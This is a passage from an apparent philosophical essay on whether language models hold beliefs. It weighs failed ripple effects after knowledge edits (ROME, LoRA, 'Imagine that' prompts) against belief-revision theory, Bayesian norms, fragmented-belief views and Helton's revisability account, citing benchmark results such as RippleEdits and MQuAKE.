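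Two people with the same beliefs can also rationally revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and, independently, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob expects her not to.

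If a model learned a consequence of the old fact from text, separately from the fact itself, it can reasonably keep that consequence as long as the new fact doesn't contradict it. For example, if an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English, the model can go on placing her career in France. But a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Rome in Italy and the tower in France contradicts itself, however it learned each claim.

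AGM also assumes a perfect reasoner. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained that $K$ contains what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes. Missing a consequence is then a failure to meet a commitment, which is a fault but doesn't show that the person lacked the original belief. Premise 1 therefore depends on the further claim that a state isn't a belief unless its holder usually meets such commitments.

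### Revising degrees of belief

Many consequences of a new fact are only probable. For example, learning where someone studied makes some occupations more likely. Bayesian theories handle such cases with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. Probabilism requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. Conditionalization requires a believer who learns something to set their credence in every possibility the new information rules out to zero, and to scale up the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

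Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Ann studied architecture. They also think that 70% of people who studied it are architects, compared with 10% of everyone else. They then learn that she did study it:

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Studied architecture, is an architect | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Studied architecture, is not an architect | 0.06 | 0.30 |
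| Studied something else, is an architect | 0.08 | 0 |
| Studied something else, is not an architect | 0.72 | 0 |

The credence that Ann is an architect rises from 0.22 to 0.70. If the evidence had made it only 95% likely that she studied architecture, the new credence would have been 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.67. A Bayesian standard therefore determines how much a belief should change, which AGM in its basic form does not. But the result depends on the 70% and 10% that the believer started with, and Bayesians disagree about how much rationality constrains these starting points.

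### Which difficulties excuse a failed ripple

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing faces the same unsolved problems as belief revision. They describe twelve open problems, four of which affect ripple tests directly. Some of these four could excuse a model's "wrong" answer, while others only make it hard to say what the right answer is.

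The right conclusion to draw from new evidence depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should support it, which seems absurd. The usual solution is that the strength of this support depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple is the last unseen object, it settles the question, but if there are billions more, it provides almost no support. Two people who disagree about the number of unseen objects can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple.

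A failed ripple can be rational if the model has an unusual background belief. If it believed that Rome was in France, it should answer "France" when asked which country a tower in Rome is in. Researchers can check for such beliefs by asking the model. Hase and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on editing had considered a model's background beliefs. That is a little harsh, since RippleEdits and MQuAKE both check that the model knows the particular facts a question requires. But neither checks for the looser background knowledge that probable consequences depend on.

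Some edits are compatible with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from a third country. David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. The same problem arises for most edits that only deny something, such as "The British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street."

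This makes single answers hard to score, but some answers are still wrong. In AGM, a believer who can't choose between several equally close worlds accepts only what is true in all of them. She would be sure that Obama and Trudeau come from the same country, without having a view on which one. A test could therefore ask about both men and check that the answers match. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the reversed question about "the famous tower in Paris" is similarly open. "Unknown" might be the most rational reply, although a benchmark could count it as a failure. The same reply would not be rational if the question were which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

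Edits also come without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A typical one is just a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", and a new answer, "London". As with the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome, it is unclear whether somebody moved the building or it was always there. Belief-revision theorists call it updating when a believer learns that the world has changed, and revision when she learns more about the same world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she learns that there is a book, but not if she learns that somebody has since put a book there.

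After an edit that places the Space Needle in England, its correct history depends on what kind of change took place, so a model without that context can be excused for getting the history wrong. It should still get the current country right, since the Space Needle would be in England either way.

Context also affects whether a rational believer should accept the new fact at all. AGM assumes that the believer always accepts it. This is one of the theory's most disputed assumptions, and rival theories let a believer reject information that isn't credible. A well-informed person who read that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, with no evidence given, would not believe it. When a reasoning model notes that an edited fact conflicts with everything else and rejects it, as in *CRANE*, it may be doing what a rational believer would do, but a ripple test counts this as a failure.

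The fourth problem is that a model may never have learned to revise its beliefs. Its training text and the human judgments used in later training are both fixed, so nothing in either stage requires it to adjust old beliefs to new information. An edit usually trains the model a little more to predict a particular word. Hase and colleagues see no reason why this should make the model revise its beliefs, although they mention some evidence that models learn more from reliable sources during finetuning.

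If a model can have coherent beliefs, they argue, then there should be some setting of its weights in which it believes the new fact and everything else fits. That setting could differ from the original in thousands of places, and nothing about a small local edit makes it likely to reach it. This difficulty doesn't affect scoring, since the right answers are as clear as before, but it does excuse the model, because the people who changed the weights are responsible for the failure. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, describes an edit as something that happens to a model from outside, not a rational response by the model. It adds that any coherence norms that apply to the model still apply afterwards, however the model reached its new state.

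Some benchmark questions avoid nearly all of these problems. Siblinghood is necessarily symmetric, whatever the model's background beliefs and wherever the information came from, so if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Prince must be that person's sibling. Likewise, a model that accepts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should reject "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". The RippleEdits score for "logical generalisation" mixes such cases with weaker rules, so it doesn't show how models do on the strict cases alone. Most two-step questions are nearly as reliable, since they add only a background fact that the tester can check.

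A defender of the argument can therefore rely on a core of clear failures. But the only explanation that applies to these failures is that the model lacks a learned way to revise beliefs, and that explanation attributes them to the edit rather than to the model's original state.

### A test against an ideal Bayesian

Researchers can measure how far an edited model falls short of a rational standard only if they know exactly what the standard requires. Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial world and trained a language model only on data from it. They took facts from Wikidata and imposed dependencies on five pairs of relations. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied, and their citizenship depends on where they were born. They call the dependent fact "downstream" and the fact it depends on "upstream". Only about a fifth of the facts had a known upstream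 fact, and the model had to memorise the rest.

From these facts they generated 204 million tokens of text in simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". To make the text unreliable, they let up to four of the ten sentences about each fact name the wrong object. They also included sentences labelled true or false and sentences with "and", "or" and "not". The model had 83 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and learned over 90% of the 100,000 facts.

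The standard was a separate Bayesian model of the same text. For upstream facts, it counted how often each object appeared. For a downstream fact, it averaged over the possible upstream facts, as in the example of Ann:

$$P(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid o_u)\, P(o_u \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the person, $o_u$ a possible school and $o_d$ a possible occupation. The Bayesian model's equivalent of an edit is just enough new evidence to make the new object at least 95% probable.

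Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a form of finetuning that adds a small correction to existing weight matrices. They restricted the correction to rank one and applied it to the second matrix of the MLP blocks, the kind of matrix that ROME changes. They trained it for 40 steps to make the new object likely. They call this method extremely similar to ROME, but it finds the change by gradient descent, without first working out a key for the subject or protecting the keys of other facts.

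The results below are for edits that should have changed the answer to a downstream question. Accuracy is the percentage of the edited language model's answers that matched the Bayesian model's, and error is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
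| Downstream fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation and another subject | 98 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits worked perfectly on their own prompts and did almost no damage to facts about other subjects, but the model almost never made the further changes they implied. One edit changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change.

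The standard behind the 1% score is open to question. The Bayesian model infers a person's occupation from the school alone. The language model had also been trained on ten sentences that stated the occupation directly, at least six of which agreed. Someone who had read those sentences could reasonably go on thinking that Coates was a producer, just as Abe went on expecting Smith to vote for the subsidy. The Bayesian answer is right only for a believer who knows that, in this world, occupation depends only on the school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the Bayesian model the dependencies, whereas the language model had to learn them from text that it could simply memorise.

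The experiment therefore clearly shows that the edit didn't spread from one fact to the other, but it is weaker evidence that a rational believer with the same information would have done better.

### A model that was never coherent

There is a further complication, which is that the model's probabilities were inconsistent before anyone edited it. Hase and colleagues checked several equations that a coherent believer's credences should satisfy and measured the average gap between the two sides. For the same group of edits, with $A$ as the edited fact and $B$ as another sentence chosen at random, the gaps were:

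| What should agree | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of completing $A$ with its object, and the probability that "$A$ is true" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| $P(A)$ and $1 - P(\text{not } A)$ | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| $P(A \text{ and } B)$ and $P(A)\,P(B)$ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B)$ and $P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$ | 0.22 | 0.22 |

(The last two equations hold only if $A$ and $B$ are independent, which is a fair assumption for sentences paired at random.) The model had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", but it seems not to have learned what those words mean.

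If a model was already incoherent before an edit, it is unclear how it could fail a test of belief by staying incoherent. If beliefs have to be coherent, the model had none before the edit, and the failure afterward adds nothing. If beliefs can be this incoherent, then incoherence after the edit isn't evidence that a belief is missing. In both cases, we can learn about the edit only from a change in coherence.

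By that measure, the results for "not", "and" and "or" are irrelevant because they barely changed. The first row is relevant, because the edit made the model more likely to produce the new object after the subject's name but not correspondingly likely to label the resulting sentence true. As with the true-or-false test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, the edit appears to have changed how the model completes the sentence more than what it believes.

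The downstream result is harder to classify. Accuracy fell from 97% to 1%, but the model could have reached 97% by memorising each person's school and occupation separately, so that the two matched only because they matched in the text. In that case, the occupation never depended on the school inside the model. The original model would already have failed the test despite its high score, and the edit would only have exposed the failure. That would be a discovery about the original model, which is what step 4 of the argument concerns. But a missing connection between two facts doesn't show that the weights supplying either fact held no belief.

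Hofweber and colleagues would add that no norm required this model to be coherent. They call a system irrational if it violates norms that apply to it, and "arational" if no such norms apply, as with a toaster. In their view, a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. A purely pretrained model's states are only supposed to help predict its training text, even if some of them represent the world accurately. Since that text contradicts itself, the best prediction may be a contradiction. Training for truthfulness can change this by giving those states a new purpose.

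Their argument for coherence starts from that purpose. Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.75 in $A$ and 0.30 in its negation, which is incoherent because the two sum to more than 1. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each credence's distance from the truth and add the results. The believer's inaccuracy is then 0.1525 if $A$ is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275 would lower it in both cases, to 0.15125 and 1.05125. The philosopher James Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the truth is. So anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent that a system aiming only to predict text lacks.

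This matters beyond one small experiment because much of the evidence about failed ripples comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are also purely pretrained. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, these models had no beliefs for an edit to miss, so their failures can't show that any particular weights weren't a belief. A functionalist in Lewis's tradition can disagree, since Lewis defines a belief by its causes and effects, not by what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues also admit a problem with human feedback, the proposed source of the new purpose. It rewards what the raters think is true, which may not be the truth.

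Current models are more coherent, though unevenly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. The calculation was the same kind of sum that gave the Bayesian targets for downstream facts. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent on some questions, even when the questions were reworded. But all the evidence was in the prompt, so these results concern reasoning about new material, not facts stored in the weights.

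Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) study something closer to stored facts in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used probes to estimate the probabilities that 12 models assigned to statements on subjects such as the locations of cities. The estimates were almost never exactly coherent, but small adjustments were usually enough to make them so. The median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

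How coherent a model seems also depends on how researchers measure its credences. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and its negation summed to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's first output token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. An edit that targets a token's probability may therefore leave the model's stated confidence unchanged. This is another of the twelve problems that Hase and colleagues list.

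A ripple test would be much more informative on a model with nearly coherent beliefs than on the 83-million-parameter model. The researchers could compare the model's coherence before and after the edit, and a large drop would be hard to attribute to incoherence that was already there.

### Three causes of failure

Hase and colleagues conclude that a model may generalise poorly after an edit because of the editing method, because it has limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or because it predicts text by many authors instead of holding consistent beliefs of its own. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because the method trained only one completion, the model was too small to have learned basic logic, and the text contradicted itself by design.

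The third cause comes from a view of language models as simulators. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them without information about who wrote each one.

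The network learned to distinguish the three kinds of author. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind, 33% with the second, and the other 36% only with the third. A simple probe could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind, 89% of the statements it produced matched what that kind of author believes.

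So the network had no consistent view of its world, although it could write as someone who did. Andreas argues that the same is true of language models trained on text by people who disagree. In his view, beliefs belong only to the authors that the model represents in a given context, and we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. He directs this objection at Hase's own 2021 study, which attributed beliefs to whole models.

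If this is right, the problem with an edit is that it doesn't specify whose belief should change. The edited model might place the tower in Rome when it writes like one kind of author and in Paris when it writes like another. Step 4 would then be true, because the weights never encoded a belief of the model's own, but it would be true even if the model had passed every ripple test.

The simulator view predicts that failures vary with the kind of author a prompt suggests. Most of the failures described so far depend instead on whether the prompt names the edited subject and on whether the edited fact is the first or second step in a chain. The two questions about Spain's capital, one of which refers to Spain through Picasso, could easily come from the same author, yet the edited model answered them differently. The editing method and where the model stores its facts explain this pattern much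 better than the simulator view does.

The idea that an edited model simulates an author might still explain some cases in which the model returns to the old answer after a passage about it, since the passage suggests a writer who believes that answer. Researchers could test this by asking the model the same question in the styles of several writers, keeping the subject's name but not mentioning the old answer.

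## Believers who miss consequences, and beliefs put in by surgery

According to Premise 1 of the argument from failed consequences, a state is a belief only if changing it changes what depends on it. People have beliefs even though nobody revises them ideally, so the premise has to allow for believers who miss some consequences. It is hard to say how many someone can miss and still have the belief.

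### Minimal rationality

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) compares three conditions on having beliefs. The weakest is the assent theory, on which people believe whatever they would affirm, even if they infer nothing from it. Such beliefs would predict almost nothing about people except what they say. The strongest condition requires believers to make every sound inference that seems useful given their beliefs and desires, which nobody could do. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of number theory, and they believed the axioms without knowing.

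Cherniak defends a condition between these two, that a believer has to make "some but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that seem useful. Cherniak leaves open whether these must include a core of very obvious inferences, but no other particular inference is necessary. A man living below a dam might be said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If he never drew useful conclusions from such beliefs, and so never thought of fleeing, Cherniak would deny that he had them.

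Cherniak adds that believers must not do too many things that make no sense given their beliefs. Otherwise, a creature that acted at random would eventually count as believing anything at all. Ripple tests need a similar safeguard against a model that answers "Rome" to every question about the Eiffel Tower.

By this standard, failing one two-step question is no evidence against a belief, but failing on every kind of consequence would be strong evidence. "Some" is vague, and Cherniak makes it more definite by considering which inferences a given kind of reasoner finds easy, so that missing an easy one counts for more. Researchers can estimate how hard an inference is for a language model from how often the unedited model makes the same kind of inference. Most MQuAKE questions were too hard for GPT-J even before editing, so missing them after an edit is weaker evidence against a belief than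 missing easy ones would be.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains why people miss even obvious inferences. In his example, Smith knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand is lit, yet he holds the match near a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. According to Cherniak, beliefs in long-term memory have almost no effect until a person recalls them, and a person can have only a few in mind at once. Smith is looking for a source of light, so he doesn't recall what he knows about ignition. If we said instead that he briefly stops believing that the match has a flame, we would have to say that people keep losing and regaining the same beliefs, because they have such lapses all the time.

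Cherniak therefore applies a lenient standard to stored beliefs and a stricter one to beliefs that a person is considering together. If Jones proves that *a* = *b* early in a long derivation and that *b* = *c* much later, he may wonder whether *a* = *c*. He still believes both equations. But if he had both in mind and couldn't see that *a* = *c*, we would doubt that he had understood them.

If a model's weights are like long-term memory and its context is like working memory, then a two-step question that requires an immediate answer tests only the lenient standard. The GPT-J that He and colleagues edited usually had both facts but seldom combined them, much like Jones. A stricter test would have the model state both facts before it answers. The psychologist McGuire found that people's beliefs become more consistent when someone merely asks them to state several related ones, which he called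 the Socratic effect. Similarly, the edited GPT-J did better on MQuAKE when it wrote out its steps.

The stricter test has a drawback, because once a model has written "Rome", it can get to "Italy" from the written word. A correct answer therefore shows only that the weights supplied "Rome" when the model needed it. Human memories also work by being available for recall, so this is no reason to deny that the weights store the fact. But whether the model has a belief or merely responds to a name then depends largely on the range of situations in which it can recall the fact.

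### Beliefs available for some purposes

Andy Egan (not the Egan who defends minimalism) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that people's beliefs are often available in some situations and not in others. In one of his examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name is Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, so no single degree of belief explains both answers.

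The best-known example comes from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. As Egan develops the case, Lewis got around using two consistent maps, one when he was on the street and the other when he was on the train, whereas someone with a single impossible map would be lost everywhere. Lewis wrote that his body of beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

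Egan describes a proposal by Elga and Rayo to represent a believer by an "access table", which lists the information available in each situation. Here is one for Lewis and for a model after the Eiffel Tower edit:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Lewis is on Nassau Street | The street and the railway both run east–west |
| Lewis is on the train | The street and the railway both run north–south |
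| A prompt names the Eiffel Tower | The tower is in Rome |
| A prompt describes the tower without naming it | The tower is in Paris |

The situations may have to include tasks as well as times and places. Stalnaker imagined a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain good strategy. Such a player could make an excellent move and give a friend terrible advice at the same moment, using different information for each task.

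There is a good case for calling an edited model a fragmented believer, because its answers depend fairly predictably on whether the prompt names the edited subject. When it does, the model's answers can reflect various consequences of the edit, such as the directions past the Colosseum. Shi's edited models also did almost as well as unedited ones on two-step questions that began with the edited fact. When the prompt doesn't name the subject, the model can often still use the old fact, as when it answered "Madrid" for the capital of Picasso's country.

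People, too, often update only some of their beliefs when they learn something new. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when the power went out, so he went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same power. He had updated his beliefs about the television but not about the computer. Egan advises functionalists not to define belief in a way that only unified believers could satisfy. On this view, missing a consequence would not count against having a belief if the consequence belonged to a different fragment of the believer's belief system.

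But the beliefs within a fragment must themselves be integrated to some degree. On the version that Egan attributes to Lewis and Stalnaker, each fragment is consistent and contains everything that follows from its contents. Without a requirement like this, we could explain any behaviour by inventing a fragment for each response. Elga and Rayo warn that if an access table divides situations too finely, it becomes just a list of what a person would do. A fragment containing only the tendency to say "Rome" after the tower's name would have this problem.

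Some failures occur inside the fragment where the new fact ought to be available. Edited models had trouble with true-or-false questions about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and with negated statements about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, although the prompts named the person in each case. If there is a core of obvious inferences, judging such statements probably belongs to it. Answers such as "unknown" fit neither the old fact nor the new one, whereas being on Nassau Street never left Lewis unable to say which way was north.

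Requiring each fragment to contain everything that follows from it would be too strict. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, distinguishes strong integration, where a belief can combine with every other belief, from weak integration, where it can combine with enough of them. People's beliefs aren't strongly integrated. For example, many people can spell "deny" but can't say whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny".

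Another of Marley-Payne's examples shows weak integration within a fragment. Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and he tells anyone who asks that he will have to go another way. In the morning, he sets off towards the bridge. His driving reflects more than habit, because he also takes his dry cleaning, which he can drop off only on the old route, and he would change course if he wanted a bagel. The state that guides his driving works together with other things he knows and wants. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would show something similar if, when asked to help plan a visit to the tower, it suggested a Rome airport, an Italian phrasebook and a walk to the Colosseum.

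An edited model would be a convincing fragmented believer if it had all of these successes:

- Researchers could specify the situation in advance, such as "prompts that name the tower", and the pattern would hold for new prompts.
- In that situation, the new fact would combine with many kinds of other facts about as reliably as unedited facts do.
- The model would reject statements that contradict the new fact, and wouldn't say "Rome" where the answer should be "Italy".
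- In other situations, the old fact would still support its own consequences, without the noise that often follows an edit.

Shi's results partly meet the second condition. The failures with true-or-false questions and negation count against the third, although they come from other models and methods. None of the experiments described so far checks all four conditions on the same edits, so some edited models may still be fragmented believers.

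### The objection from surgery

When people learn that a building has moved, they may be surprised, recall what they knew about the old location and work out what else must change. Much of the ripple effect comes from this process. An edit skips it, so failed ripple effects may show only that the model never learned the new fact in the ordinary way.

Suppose a surgeon could alter one memory trace in a woman who knows Paris well, so that she answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Nobody has told her anything new about the tower. Whether we should say she believes it is in Rome depends on what she says and does next.

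| After the operation | What she does | What this suggests about the altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| She has no time to reflect | She says "Rome", then "France" when asked for the country | Very little, since she may have learned "France" separately |
| She has time, but nothing reminds her of the conflict | She books a flight to Rome to see the tower, and tells a friend about the day she climbed it in Paris | It works as a belief in one fragment |
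| She notices the conflict and keeps "Rome" | She decides that somebody must have moved the tower, and now says it is in Italy | She is reasoning from it, as people do from beliefs |
| She notices the conflict and drops "Rome" | She says it was the first word that came to mind, but she remembers the tower in Paris | It was either a belief that she gave up or only an urge to say a word |

The surgeon made the same change in every case. The woman fails a ripple test in the first case and passes it in the third because in the third she had time and a reason to reflect. We therefore can't tell from a single failed ripple whether the altered trace is a belief. In the fourth case, whether she believed that the tower was in Rome depends on what she did before she noticed the conflict. She probably did believe it if she had already booked the flight, but it is hard to tell if she had only said "Rome".

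We shouldn't conclude from any of these cases that the original trace never held her belief that the tower was in Paris. She may have used that trace every time she thought about where the tower was, even if other memories can now produce "France". Yet Step 4 of the argument concludes that a model's original weights never held the belief.

A defender can reply that the surgery excuses the woman only for missing consequences she had stored separately. Suppose she has never considered how far the Eiffel Tower is from the Colosseum. To answer, she has to use some memory of where the tower is. If the altered memory is her only one, she should say the two are close together, without having to learn anything first. If she says they are more than a thousand kilometres apart, she must have another memory of the tower's location.

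This is a good reply, but the second memory may have been only a backup, like Clouseau's belief about the hotel. Its survival therefore doesn't rule out that the altered trace helped produce her earlier answers.

The woman could remember her conclusion that the tower is in Italy, but a model's weights don't change during a conversation, so a closer comparison is a patient who can't form new lasting memories. Each day the patient would start again with "Rome", perhaps notice the conflict and work out some consequences, and then forget them. We can reasonably expect her to work them out again when she has the chance, but not to know them already.

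Egan argues that when people form beliefs in unreliable ways, keeping the resulting beliefs in a separate fragment can limit the damage. So it may even be rational for a belief put in by surgery not to spread. But this doesn't explain the failures of edited models, because nothing suggests that they isolate edits for being unreliable. Whether an edit spreads seems to depend on factors such as how similar the keys are.

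### Whether a belief must be open to revision

The case of the woman who drops "Rome" raises the question of whether a mental state must be revisable to be a belief. Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It* that it must. She reasons that people rationally ought to revise a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that a person ought to revise a state only if she can do so with the mental mechanisms and skills she already has. For example, someone who can't read Mandarin isn't obliged to change her mind because of a Mandarin text, even if she could take lessons. It follows that people can revise all their beliefs, though they often don't.

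The view concerns how people revise beliefs, not how they form them. A state that a surgeon put in could therefore be a belief.

The main objection comes from one of Helton's own cases. Sheryl correctly learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays and she sees the flyers, but she still turns up every Friday. She sincerely says that the market is on Fridays and reasons from it. It seems obvious that she believes it, but Helton's view implies that she doesn't.

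Helton accepts this result and argues that sincerity, action and inference are not enough for belief, even together. Her example is a character in a novel whose uncle molests her, and who copes by living in a fantasy that he is a vampire. Helton thinks the character sincerely asserts the fantasy, acts on it and reasons from it without believing it. That description of a disturbed mind is disputable, and it is a weak basis for denying that Sheryl has a belief.

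Neil Van Leeuwen, commenting on a draft of Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, objected to inferring facts from norms. A dog's owners may insist that it ought to come when they call, but this doesn't show that the dog can hear them. Helton replied that she would give up the norm if people turned out to be unable to revise most of their views, but that the evidence suggests they can.

Michael Bishop imagined two people with the same lesion, only one of whom ever meets evidence against her view. By the draft's definition, the one who never meets it could have a belief that the other lacks, although the two were physically identical until the evidence appeared. Helton answered that having a belief depends on whether a person would revise the view if she met such evidence. She also conceded to Bishop that a state's being a belief doesn't explain why it guides action, since other kinds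 of acceptance guide action in the same way. If so, ripple tests can't distinguish beliefs from other kinds of acceptance, because they measure only how a state affects answers and actions.

The draft also applies the view to machines, judging each kind of creature by its own typical mechanisms. Retraining a model seems more like teaching someone Mandarin than like the model using a skill it already has. That leaves the prompt as the model's means of responding to evidence. But a prompt can't change the model's weights. If revising a belief means changing them, then no fact in the weights is a belief, whether or not it was edited. This result gives no reason to single out the edited site.

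Revision could instead mean that the model stops answering "Rome" for the rest of the conversation. Edited models can do this. Xie and colleagues restored old answers by adding a Wikipedia passage to the prompt. But in the draft, Helton counts a change as rational only if it happens in the right way. Someone might read that the government has captured an alien, fall off his chair in shock, and lose his belief that there are no aliens because he hit his head. On Helton's view, this isn't rational revision. A passage that brings back "Paris" just by mentioning it may be closer to the blow on the head than to a response to evidence. Researchers could check this by challenging an edited fact with a reliable source and an unreliable one, both mentioning Paris, and comparing how the model answers.

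An edit that no evidence could undo would have the opposite problem, because it would leave the model in Sheryl's position. On Helton's view, making an edited fact more resistant to challenge could therefore make it less like a belief.

People's responses to evidence are uneven too. Marley-Payne describes a teenager who would change his mind about the job market if his friends told him he was wrong, but not if his family did. Helton's view allows for this because the teenager can still revise his opinion. But a repaired premise 1 should not require this ability, because the requirement depends on a disputed verdict about Sheryl, and unedited weights may not meet it either.

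### A repaired first premise

The repaired premise can be stated as follows:

> A state is the belief that *p* only if replacing it would change a good share of the conclusions the system draws from *p*. This need only hold in some broad kind of situation, and when the system has the relevant facts in mind together and a chance to combine them.

"A good share" means about as many consequences as the same system gets right for comparable unedited facts. A minimum also applies, because a system that drew no consequences from any of its facts would have no beliefs. The easiest inferences, such as rejecting the statement that the tower is not in Rome, matter most. Consequences that the system stored separately don't count, because the original state didn't produce them.

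The "broad kind of situation" allows for fragmented believers, but researchers have to specify it before they see the results. A language model has the facts in mind together when both are in its context. Failing to combine them there is much worse than failing to answer a two-step question immediately. The amount of reasoning the system should be allowed depends on how much it usually needs for inferences of the same difficulty.

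"Replacing" a state means leaving the system in roughly the state it would have been in if it had learned the rival fact. Destroying the old state or adding a response to one wording is not enough. ROME's search for a new value does not ensure that the result resembles what learning would have produced. A failed ripple effect after such an edit is evidence against a belief in the original weights only if there is separate evidence of that resemblance.

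## Edits that spread: documents and prompts

One way to test whether an edit resembles learning is to introduce the same fact by other means and compare the consequences. If the model then answers "Italy" when asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, it can draw that consequence, so the failure after a ROME edit must come from the editing method or from where in the model the edit was made.

Separating the effect of the editing method from the effect of where the edit is made is harder, because other methods usually change additional weights or none at all. Researchers would have to apply the better method only to the weights that were originally edited. Feng and colleagues came close when they finetuned only OLMo's early layers, and some consequences of the new facts did follow.

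A fair comparison uses the same model, fact and supporting information for both methods. It uses only questions whose answers the model hasn't read, since otherwise one method could pass just because the model repeats its training text. It also measures damage to unrelated facts.

### Stating the fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative is an in-context edit. Before each question, Cohen and colleagues added one sentence that began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They did not change the model's weights. Averaged over the three groups of edits in RippleEdits, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3, a closed model that they could edit only this way, averaged between 77.7% and 90.3%.

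Some of this lead comes from the damage that ROME does. The scores for LLaMA on two of the six criteria, in percent, were:

| Criterion and group of edits | ROME | "Imagine that" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation, random subjects | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Logical generalisation, popular subjects | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Relation specificity, random subjects | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Relation specificity, popular subjects | 20.6 | 78.0 |

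Relation specificity covers facts that should stay the same, and it improved more than logical generalisation in both groups. A prompt can't erase what the model's weights store about a subject, so prompting has an advantage on relation specificity even if the model draws no consequences from the new fact. The 35-point gain in logical generalisation for popular subjects is better evidence that the new fact spread.

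When in-context edits failed, the model usually abstained. In LLaMA, 71% of these failures were answers such as "unknown" and 11% were the old answer. For ROME, the figures were 45% and 20.5%. Abstaining can be sensible when a model is given an imagined fact, as it can be after an edit.

The prompt does much less for some models and questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RippleCoT*, compared it with a longer prompt that also contains five worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. Accuracy, in percent, was:

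| Model and benchmark | ROME | "Imagine that" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE | 18.1 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE | 12.2 | 20.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 48.4 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 68.7 | 82.0 | 89.8 |

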